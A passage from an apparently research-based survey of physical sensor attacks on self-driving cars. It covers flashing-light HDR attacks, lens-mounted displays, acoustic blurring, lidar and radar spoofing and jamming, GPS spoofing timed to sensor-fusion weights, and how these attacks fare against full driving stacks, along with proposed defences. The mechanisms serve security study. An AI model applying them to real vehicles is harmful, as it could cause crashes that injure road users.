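With a printed pattern, the camera works correctly and the error arises later, in the model or the depth calculation. An attacker can also interfere with the measurement itself. In sensor spoofing, the attacker sends a false signal that the sensor records as a real measurement. In blinding, or jamming, the false signal is so strong or frequent that the real one is lost. In both cases, the model may work as intended but receive data that no longer match the road.

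These attacks don't require a network, but the attacker's equipment usually has to be well aimed, close to the vehicle or attached to it. The exact conditions depend on what the sensor measures.

### Flashing light and merged exposures

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel during an exposure. A night scene can contain both headlights and unlit pedestrians, and no single exposure time suits both. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession, short ones to preserve detail in bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image.

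The merging software assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used a flashing light to break that assumption. The light that the flashes add to exposure $b$ is proportional to

$$Q_b=E\int_{W_b}p(t)\,dt ,$$

where $E$ is the strength of the light at the camera, $W_b$ is the period during which the exposure lasts, and $p(t)$ describes the flashing on a scale from 0 to 1. A long exposure usually overlaps with more of the flashes than a short one.

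Suppose a camera takes exposures of 0.8 and 50 milliseconds, and a patch of road contributes 10 units of brightness per millisecond. The two exposures should record 8 and 500 units. If a flash adds 300 units to the long exposure only, the software calculates a brightness of 10 units per millisecond from the short exposure and 16 from the long one. How it handles the mismatch depends on the maker's unpublished code. Some cameras produced an image that was too bright, and others produced one that was almost black.

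The attacker does not need to know the exposure times or synchronise the flashes with them. In the main indoor tests, the light pointed straight at the camera from 2 metres away in a dark room. The researchers compared it with a steady light of equal measured brightness and with irregular flashing, to separate the effect of timing from that of ordinary glare.

| Camera | At least 50% darker than under steady light | At least 50% darker than under irregular flashing | At least 80% darker than under steady light | At least 80% darker than under irregular flashing |
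|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% of frames | 25.1% | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 19.7% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 27.0% | 30.3% | 1.0% | 6.3% |

Three other cameras had no frames this dark. The Wyze, a home security camera, switched to its low-visibility mode in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the trials with the other lights.

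The camera without HDR took single exposures, yet more than a quarter of its frames lost at least half their brightness. Strong flashing must therefore also disturb cameras in ways that don't depend on HDR, although near-total darkening was much rarer on this camera.

The attack also has a short range. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness was 61 units at 2 metres, 29 at 4 metres and 13 at 8 metres. Turning the light 30 degrees away from the camera reduced the change from 61 units to 15, and in a dimly lit room the change almost disappeared. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest distances. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a roadside light would have little time to affect the camera, although a light on a vehicle just ahead would have longer.

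Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars through software called OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera at the same height. When an object stood in front of the car, the display showed a red, blocked path with the light off and no path with the light flashing. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of the frames. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, and the pedestrian's contrast with the background increased.

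This test had no steady light for comparison, so ordinary glare may account for some of the result. The researchers recorded the video and the display but not the driving model's internal output, and the car never moved.

The proposed defence checks each exposure before merging and discards one whose brightness does not fit the reference. In 756 simulated night scenes with a corrupted long exposure, the program found the bad exposure every time and never rejected a good one. The median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. The prototype needed 109 milliseconds per image, but a camera running at 30 frames per second produces one every 33 milliseconds. The test covered only one kind of corruption. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same moment, which removes the gap between exposures that this attack depends on.

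### Stripes, flare and infrared

Flashing light can affect a single exposure because many cameras read an image row by row. If the light changes during the readout, some rows record a different colour or brightness from others. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, an attack that uses LEDs to put stripes across a traffic sign in the recorded image. People do not notice the flicker, but the classifier misidentifies the striped sign. A camera that exposes all its rows at once would not record such stripes.

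An attacker can also change one part of a camera's view with light from outside that part. Reflections inside a lens produce the spots known as lens flare. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) used these reflections, together with the camera's automatic exposure, to project patterns into a camera from a distance. The patterns could create a false object or alter a real one. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) notes that infrared projections can have a similar effect while remaining invisible to people, because some camera sensors detect infrared light.

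Aiming light at a moving car's sensors is difficult. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laser attacks on cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time.

### A display fixed in front of the lens

An attacker who can touch the vehicle does not have to aim at its sensors from a distance. In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) built EvilEye, a small transparent display placed in front of a camera. Earlier researchers had stuck transparent printed patterns to a lens, but a fixed pattern cannot adapt to different signs and lighting. EvilEye uses a second sensor to detect which object is coming into view, then displays a pattern prepared for that object. The pattern could, for example, make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

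The camera records a distorted version of the displayed pattern, because the display shifts and compresses the colours and is so close to the lens that the pattern is out of focus. Han and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict how a displayed pattern would look in the recorded image. They optimised their patterns through this network while simulating changes in distance, perspective and lighting, much as in expectation over transformation. In their tests on traffic-sign recognition, the patterns withstood changes in lighting better than earlier physical attacks had.

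EvilEye shows how an attack can be adjusted during a drive even if the vehicle has no modem. EvilEye suggests that the second sensor could be a satellite tracker combined with a map of traffic signs, or that the attacker could watch the car and control the display remotely. The display would then have its own radio link, which isolating the vehicle would not affect.

Some cars detect an obstructed camera and switch off automated steering. To avoid triggering this response, EvilEye uses a see-through display and patterns that resemble ordinary colour errors in the lens. A person who cleans or inspects the cameras before each trip could still find the device, and for a fleet that returns to a depot every day, this may be a more reliable defence than software. The inspection also has to cover the condition of the glass, since even a small scratch can spread a bright light into a streak across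 the image.

### Sound that shakes the camera

Many cameras contain a stabiliser that measures the camera's movement and shifts the lens or image sensor to compensate. The motion sensor has a tiny suspended mass, and sound at the right frequency makes the mass vibrate. The stabiliser then compensates for movement that never happened, which blurs the image. If the false rotation has a speed of $\omega$ radians per second, the exposure lasts $t$ seconds and the focal length is $f$ pixels, the blur is approximately

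$$b\approx f\,\omega\,t .$$

With $f=1000$, $\omega=0.5$ and $t=0.02$, the blur is 10 pixels long. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away is also 10 pixels wide in that image, so the blur could remove most of the detail that a detector needs.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues introduced this attack in *Poltergeist* (2021). According to *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026), the attack made common object detectors fail in nearly all cases, but it worked only at short range because it used ultrasound, which fades quickly in air.

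Their own experiment used lower-pitched sounds and a webcam with no stabiliser. They fixed the webcam rigidly to a loudspeaker, pointed it at a monitor displaying 100 photographs and ran the YOLO11 detector on the recordings. At the worst frequencies, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by more than 7%. In one recording, the detector labelled a traffic light as a person. The researchers think the webcam's small autofocus lens vibrated because it was light and free to move.

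The experiment extends the problem to cameras without stabilisers, but the effect was much weaker than in *Poltergeist*. The loudspeaker could also shake the webcam directly through the mount, so the results cannot be used to estimate how a loudspeaker beside a road would affect a camera behind a windscreen. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues expect low sounds to work from farther away because such sounds travel better. They name poor damping as one cause of the effect, which suggests that a softer mount would help. They did not test either the longer range or a softer mount.

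### False objects in lidar data

Lidar emits a laser pulse and times its echo. Because the light travels to the object and back, an echo that returns after time $t$ means that the object is at a distance of

$$d=\frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. Each nanosecond of delay therefore adds 15 centimetres. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts an object 30 metres away. If the echo arrives 100 nanoseconds later, the object appears to be 45 metres away, or 15 metres farther than it really is. The lidar repeats the measurement in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, which is what the perception model receives.

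A basic lidar accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that reaches its receiver while it is measuring. An attacker's pulse creates a false point 10 metres away if it arrives about 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used equipment that detected the lidar's pulses and fired a laser back after a chosen delay. The Velodyne lidar in this test fired in a constant sequence, so the researchers could predict its later pulses and arrange the false points in a particular shape.

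The perception model will not necessarily classify a few false points as a car. The researchers therefore combined the laser with an optimisation method that searched for arrangements of points likely to be misclassified as one. This is the same problem as designing an adversarial patch, except that the attacker can only change the points that the laser can reach.

False points can also mislead the software that finds the car's position by matching the current point cloud to the stored map. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) calculated which parts of a scan most influenced that match and used this to choose where to put the laser. In experiments with ground vehicles, they produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms they tested. An accurate map does not prevent this error, because the false points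 are in the scan.

### Hiding real objects from lidar

An attacker can also make real objects disappear from the point cloud, for example by exploiting the filters that clean the data. Lidar software often discards points very close to the sensor because they usually come from the car's own body. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) used false echoes to replace real points with ones that the software would discard, which left a gap in the model's input where the obstacle should have been.

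A cruder method floods the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar's own, so the attacker does not have to predict when the lidar will fire. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that nearly every measurement during the attack includes several false echoes, and the recorded distances become random. The lidar may still record as many points as before, but those that should form a pedestrian are scattered along the line of sight.

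Newer lidars have two features that hinder spoofing, though makers added them to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with each other. The first, timing randomisation, varies when each pulse leaves, so an attacker who expects a fixed schedule will place the false points at the wrong distances. A random shift of up to 100 nanoseconds spreads them over 15 metres, enough to destroy the shape of a false car. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which presents a later attack on localisation, describes this randomisation as an effective defence against false points and says its own attack depends on knowing the lidar's scan pattern.

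The second feature is pulse fingerprinting. The lidar sends pulses in pairs with a changing interval between them and accepts only echoes with the same interval. An attacker's single pulses, or pairs with the wrong interval, should have no effect.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested spoofing attacks on nine lidar models. Most earlier research had used one older Velodyne model. Flooding the sensor with pulses hid objects from most of the newer lidars they tested. Timing randomisation could prevent an attacker from creating a false object, but flooding could still hide a real one because the pulses did not need to be timed. In 2025 the same group defeated the fingerprinting defence with an adapted flood, and later tests included moving vehicles.

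Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, explain why the interval alone is a weak fingerprint. A dense stream of pulses contains so many pairs that some will have nearly the right interval by chance. Their chip therefore varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well. It accepts a pair with measured interval $\hat{\Delta t}$ and strength ratio $\hat r$ only if both are close to the values $\Delta t$ and $r$ that the lidar chose for that measurement:

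$$|\hat{\Delta t}-\Delta t|\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad|\hat r-r|\le\epsilon .$$

The limits $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ allow for small measurement errors. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the lidar sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3, and 1% of the light returns, the echoes have strengths of 0.05 and 0.03, still a ratio of 5 to 3.

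Without this defence, the flood destroyed every measurement in an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away. With it, 73% of the point cloud remained correct, and the pedestrian was visible again. The result is preliminary because the chip did not check the fingerprints during the attack; the researchers scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and checked the recorded data afterwards. They tested only the flood, and note that stopping an attacker who captures and relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

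Checking for an attack on the chip has an advantage over checking later, because software that examines a finished point cloud can perhaps raise an alarm but cannot recover an echo that the sensor has already lost. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* takes an intermediate approach and tries to rebuild the scene from the full received signal, which contains more information than the single distance that a lidar normally reports.

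### Mirrors, shadows and bent light

Pulse fingerprints cannot stop an attack that uses the lidar's own light. A mirror sends the pulse in another direction, and the lidar cannot detect the change. If a mirror 10 metres ahead reflects the pulse sideways onto a wall 5 metres away, the light returns by the same path and the lidar records a point 15 metres straight ahead, where there may be only empty road. If the mirror directs the pulse into open space, no echo returns and the lidar does not detect whatever stands behind the mirror.

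Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested both effects on an automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving stack. According to their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), a mirror of 0.18 square metres (about 42 centimetres square) was enough to make the software detect a vehicle that did not exist. They consider defending against such reflections an open problem because every pulse the sensor receives is genuine.

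A lidar model may also treat the shadow behind an object, the empty area the laser cannot reach, as evidence that the object is there. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created false shadows at distances of 1 to 14 metres. Their defence against these attacks detected all of them and kept the accuracy of ordinary object detection high.

Film placed on a sensor can shift everything the sensor records. In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which won a best-paper award at the same USENIX symposium, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. The film works on both cameras and lidar, but the attacker has to put it on the sensor by hand, as Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. Many automated vehicles have both sensors on the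 outside, where anyone walking past a parked vehicle can reach them.

The film leaves objects looking much as they did before but moves them to one side. With a shift of 20 degrees, the apparent sideways displacement of an object at distance $d$ is

$$s=d\sin 20^\circ\approx 0.34\,d .$$

A 20-degree shift makes an object 20 metres straight ahead appear almost 7 metres to the side, about two lanes away. In laboratory tests and on a research vehicle, a shift of this size seriously disrupted camera-based lane detection and the lidar-based estimate of the vehicle's own movement. The object detectors' confidence hardly changed, so a safety check that looks only for low confidence would miss the attack.

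Calipari and colleagues suggest looking for optical traces of the film and for scenes that make no sense, such as a lane that runs through a building. Before each trip, the vehicle could also compare the sensor's view at the depot with a reference. A 20-degree shift would move every fixed landmark by the same angle, which should be easy to detect if somebody has measured the correct positions beforehand.

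### Ultrasonic parking sensors

Ultrasonic sensors also measure distance by timing an echo, but they use sound, which travels at only about 343 metres per second. An echo after 10 milliseconds means an obstacle is about 1.7 metres away. Cars use these sensors mainly for parking and other slow manoeuvres.

In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) attacked the ultrasonic parking sensors of a Tesla Model S and several other cars. Fake pulses made the cars detect obstacles that did not exist, and continuous ultrasound masked the echoes from real ones. The equipment had to be near the car and within the sensor's field of detection. The low speed of parking limits the damage, but a car moving without a driver could still hit a person standing close to it. Tesla has since removed ultrasonic sensors from its new cars and estimates the same distances with cameras, which have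 their own weaknesses.

In 2018, several of the same researchers proposed two defences. One varies the pulse so that the sensor can recognise its own echo, similar to lidar fingerprinting. The other compares neighbouring sensors, since all those that can detect a real obstacle should report consistent distances. Ultrasound can also carry inaudible commands to a car's microphones, but that attack targets speech recognition rather than distance measurement.

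### Why isolation leaves radio inputs open

Radar and satellite positioning must receive radio waves from outside the vehicle, so removing the modem leaves these inputs open. A gateway cannot filter the waves because it filters only messages. Once the radar has turned a false echo into data, that data comes from the vehicle's own sensor over the normal internal connection. The only way to close the input completely is to do without the sensor.

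Most automotive radar sends a signal whose frequency rises steadily and then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies indicates the distance. If the frequency rises at a rate of $S$, a difference of $f_b$ corresponds to a distance of

$$R=\frac{c\,f_b}{2S}.$$

A false echo with an extra delay of 100 nanoseconds therefore adds 15 metres to the measured distance, as with lidar. The radar also measures speed from small changes between successive echoes, so a convincing false car needs a consistent speed as well as a distance.

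An attacker has to imitate the rising signal closely, but its settings differ from one radar to another. *MadRadar* (2024), by Hunt, Angell and colleagues at Duke University, removed the need to know these settings in advance. The system receives the target's transmissions, estimates the settings in real time and sends back a matching false signal. It could add an object to the radar's point cloud, remove a real one or move one. The team demonstrated all three attacks with a physical prototype built on software-defined radios, which generate their signals in software.

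To hide an object, the false signal raises the background level around the object's real echo, so that the radar's detection program no longer registers it. The attacker needs radio equipment within the radar's field of view but doesn't have to aim it as precisely as a laser. A radar could make the attack harder by changing its signal unpredictably, but only if the changes came faster than the attacker could measure them, and *MadRadar* was designed to measure quickly.

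Satellite positioning signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a weak transmitter nearby can drown them out or replace them. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and a one-microsecond error in one of those times changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 300 metres. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin. Europe's Galileo satellites now send data that a suitable receiver can authenticate, which prevents simple forgery but does not fully protect against an attacker who records genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay.

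A self-driving car rarely relies on satellites alone. It combines them with lidar and motion sensors, and gives more weight to whichever source seems more precise at the time. In a simple version with two sources, lidar with an uncertainty of $\sigma_L$ and satellites with an uncertainty of $\sigma_G$, the weight of the satellite position is

$$w_G=\frac{1/\sigma_G^2}{1/\sigma_L^2+1/\sigma_G^2}.$$

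If the uncertainty is 0.1 metres for the lidar position and 0.5 metres for the satellite position, the satellite position has a weight of about 4%. A false offset of 1 metre in the satellite position then moves the combined estimate by about 4 centimetres. If the lidar uncertainty rises to 1 metre, for instance on a road with few landmarks, the weight of the satellite position rises to 80% and the same offset moves the estimate by 80 centimetres.

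Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found that such moments occur in a real fusion program. Their simulated attacker follows the car, sends a small false offset and watches for the car to start drifting, which indicates that the satellite data have gained influence. The attacker then quickly increases the offset. On six recordings of real sensor data, the best attack settings pushed the estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the wrong lane of traffic in at least 91.3%. The main target was the localisation program in Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform.

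The researchers added the false positions to recorded data rather than transmitting a signal to a moving car, so these percentages describe the fusion program more than a complete attack on the road. Still, they make it less reassuring that a car uses satellites only as a supplement, as Waymo says its cars do, because a source with little influence on average can have a great deal for a few seconds. Capping the weight of satellite data would limit the attack, but it would also make it harder for genuine satellite data to correct the car's position after a lidar error.

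## How these attacks fare against a whole vehicle

Several stages between a car's detector and its brakes or steering can keep an error in a single image from changing how the car drives. A tracker links detections from successive frames and keeps an object on its list for a while after the detector loses it. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those from lidar and radar. A stored map may contain a stop sign that the camera misses, and planning rules can reject a path that leaves the route. Most published success rates for printed patterns come from tests on single images, so they leave out all these stages.

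### From frames to driving decisions

Suppose a pattern hides a stop sign in 80% of frames, and the tracker drops an object only after ten missed frames in a row. If every frame were independent of the others, the probability of missing ten particular frames would be

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11 .$$

An 80% success rate against the detector would then be only 11% against the tracker if the ten frames are specific ones, such as the last ten before the car has to brake. Over an approach of 100 frames, the chance that the detector misses the sign ten times in a row at some point is above 90%, but early misses may not help the attacker, because the detector can find the sign again.

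Trackers differ in how many missed frames they allow before dropping an object. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses settings from three trackers. Baidu's Apollo drops an object after 6 missed frames, Autoware after 5 and a research tracker after 40. If an attack hides a sign in 80% of frames, the chance that it hides the sign in 6 particular frames in a row is 26%, and for 40 frames it is about 0.01%. The same trackers need three or four detections in a row before they start tracking an object. If the detector finds the sign in only 20% of frames, the chance that it finds the sign in four particular frames in a row is 0.16%. Tracking therefore protects a sign that the car has already registered, but it can help an attacker who hides the sign from the start.

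Real frames are far from independent. At 30 mph, a car whose camera takes 20 frames per second moves only about 67 centimetres between frames. The sign has nearly the same size, angle and lighting in both images, so a pattern that works in one usually works in the next. Very different attacks can therefore have the same 80% average. A pattern that works in every frame on four days out of five, perhaps because it needs sunlight, defeats the tracker on 80% of approaches. Another pattern could work in 80% of frames on every approach but never defeat the tracker, because it always fails in the frames just before the braking point.

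### Stop signs in a simulated driving stack

Wang's group tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car drive past the sign. They printed altered signs at full size, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, along the line a car would take. They ran four object detectors on the videos and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they then randomly removed the sign from the detector's output as often as the detector had missed it at that distance. The rest of the stack was a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and controllers for speed and steering. The car made ten runs at each speed tested, from 25 to 35 mph.

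None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation. Yet the stickers that Eykholt's group designed against YOLO had a 71.2% success rate against YOLOv2, the highest of the five. The success rates at different distances explain most of this discrepancy.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected | Counted as attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
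| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Beyond 20 metres, this detector missed the unaltered sign too, but every miss of the altered sign counted as a success for the attack. By the same measure, the unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of about 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The stickers made a difference only at the closest distances, when it was too late to stop or nearly so.

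A car travelling at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. An attack has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car passes that point, and anything it does afterwards is wasted.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around this distance. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for signs of all sizes in the image equally. But if a sign of width $L$ is at distance $D$ and the camera has a focal length of $f$ pixels, its width in the image is $s=fL/D$. The sign grows slowly while it is far away and quickly when it is near. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which it has roughly size $s$ is proportional to

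$$\frac{1}{s^2},$$

so a width of 30 pixels occurs about four times as often as one of 60 pixels. The redesigned optimisation used these frequencies and included only the distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car has to brake.

Either change alone raised the average violation rate to between 20% and 30%. Together they raised it from zero to around 70%, counting only the speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. Results still varied considerably. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the new pattern hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, and the car ran the sign every time. At 25 mph, the car could wait to brake until it was much closer to the sign, where the pattern hardly worked, and even a further modified version caused only one violation in ten runs.

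Braking style also mattered. With gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, a car at 35 mph has to start slowing 36 metres before the sign. With that braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. It caused none when the car braked firmly, because the car could start braking later, which gave the detector more time to recover.

Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version caused them in about 82%. At 35 mph, the original pattern caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector.

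These experiments used white-box attacks, and the simulated car relied on its camera to detect the objects. The simulation removed detections at random, which treats the frames within each distance band as independent. Misses tend to cluster, which would make long gaps between detections more likely in the bands where an attack works only some of the time. The zero violations may therefore understate the danger of the original attacks, although clustering would matter little where the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames.

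### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The stacks in production cars are secret, so outsiders have to rely on surrogate models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its altered signs still consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. But success against one system is weak evidence that an attack will work on others, and later researchers also tended to test a single car.

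*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four, but named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs, three recognised speed limits, and one did both.

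The team recreated three attacks that hide signs and designed each on two surrogate models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it succeeded all three times, hiding the stop sign from the same car in both cases. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. One of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20% of the time in its own paper, so both high and low success rates on research models would have been a poor guide to this car. Another attack's paper had reported success on an unidentified commercial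 car, but the attack failed on all four cars tested here.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, as if all of a brand's models used the same system. The team also tested at walking pace and recorded only what the dashboard showed, not whether a car would have braked.

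Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars stored a sign and its location until the car had passed it, which may explain some of the failures. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds. When they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the place where the sign had stood, the car still responded as if it were there.

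With this kind of memory, hiding a sign is harder and faking one is easier. Suppose a car has $m$ separate opportunities to register a sign during its approach, and the attack succeeds with probability $x$ at each. If they are independent, the probabilities of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-x)^m .$$

An attacker has to succeed on every attempt to hide a sign, but only once to create a false one. With a success probability of $x=0.5$ per attempt and $m=5$ attempts, he has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one.

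The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to their own outdoor recordings. On unfamiliar research models, the three hiding attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% per frame but only 12.6% over a whole approach. An earlier team had designed both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. Their calculated success rates over a whole approach were 12.4% and 64.2% respectively, although the hiding attack had the higher rate on single frames. As with the tracker, the formula assumes that successes in different frames are independent. If they cluster, hiding a sign is easier than calculated.

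The one car without memory also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and the car that failed to display the stop sign had memory. Something other than memory, perhaps the systems' training data or a different model design, must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

### Patches against complete driving agents

Planning and control can also cancel an error after the perception model has made it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to test three complete, unmodified driving programs from a public competition. All three drove by camera, and the researchers knew the parameters of the programs' models. They placed patches in the scene that were meant to stop the car, steer it out of its lane or make it miss a turn.

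The stopping patches worked on all three programs. A patch of random noise did not stop the car, and neither did a patch designed without allowing for how the simulator would render its colours. The attack therefore depended on both the optimised pattern and its colours reaching the camera more or less intact. The researchers had switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch because daylight bleached it, so a real patch would be harder to make work in changing sunlight.

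Steering patches initially failed every time. In TCP and NEAT, the two programs where the researchers analysed these failures in detail, the model plots a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and throttle commands. The patches shifted those points, but both programs also compare the model's direction with the next point on the route according to satellite positioning. If the two differ too much, the car follows the route.

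When the researchers disabled this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed on course without the rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But it makes the car depend on satellite positioning, which the researchers assumed the attacker could not alter. An attacker who could also spoof the satellite signal might be able to use the same rule to attack the car.

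As with fake and hidden signs, how much of the stack an attacker has to fool can depend on whether he wants to stop the car or steer it. Designers generally want a car to stop when one part detects danger, so an attacker who wants it to stop may have to fool only that part. He usually has to get past every check to make the car do something dangerous while moving.

### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

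Early lidar attacks also failed against complete perception software. In 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reported that replaying false laser signals without further design did not make Apollo detect an obstacle. The false points were far fewer than those from a real car and covered a much narrower angle. In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* described how a false vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead would make a fast-moving car brake hard in Apollo's simulator.

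Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that before 2025, nobody had tested lidar spoofing on a vehicle travelling faster than about 5 km/h. At 100 metres, a slight aiming error can make the laser miss the sensor by several metres, and the laser must stay on target for many frames to hide an object. The team built roadside equipment that found and followed the lidar automatically, and tested the equipment on a private road.

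The attack began when a car approaching at 60 km/h was up to 110 metres away, and it hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, which assumes braking at about 7 metres per second squared with no delay. A real car would have to react sooner, so the attack lasted longer than it needed to.

The version adapted to lidars with pulse fingerprinting succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. If the lidar then recovered immediately, the car would have about 1.2 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and begin braking before the 20-metre point. In other tests at 60 km/h, the equipment added more than 1,000 false points to the lidar's data.

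A person drove the car in the high-speed tests, which measured detection and not how an automated vehicle would respond. Sato and colleagues tested that response on a small research vehicle that ran Autoware and traveled at no more than 15 km/h. The vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car about the size of an SUV and hit it. The researchers also made the vehicle react to a wall that did not exist. Its lidar software used a conventional clustering algorithm to group nearby points into objects, so the crash did not require an error in a trained model.

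Together, the tests show that an attacker can hide an object from a lidar at normal urban speeds and that a lidar-based driving stack can crash as a result, but no test shows both at once. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks through the entire stack, states that a collision requires lidar to dominate the sensor fusion and the object to stay hidden continuously until the car is close. Similarly, false points like those Nagata and colleagues used against localisation make the car drift only if lidar dominates the position estimate. In a car that brakes whenever its camera detects a pedestrian, an attack on the lidar alone might have no effect.

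### Five attacks on a small car

Almost all these attacks come from outside the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compares attacks through the camera's view with attacks through the car's software and network. The test vehicle was a small research car that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network used the camera's view of the road to calculate a point to steer towards. The researchers ran ten trials per variant, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack.

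Two of the five attacks alter the camera image just before it reaches the model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps. A man-in-the-middle attack replaces data as it passes between parts of the system. Denial of service delays or discards images. The fifth attack projects false lane markings onto the road.

| Attack | Average change in steering | Loss of frame rate | Needs access to the car's software or network |
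|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.27 | 21% | Yes |
| PGD | 0.42 | 69% | Yes |
| Man in the middle, false image | 0.34 | 1% | Yes |
| Man in the middle, false steering command | 0.72 | Under 1% | Yes |
| Denial of service, delayed images | 0.07 | 75% | Yes |
| Denial of service, discarded images | 0.08 | 75% | Yes |
| Projected lane markings | 0.27 | None | No |

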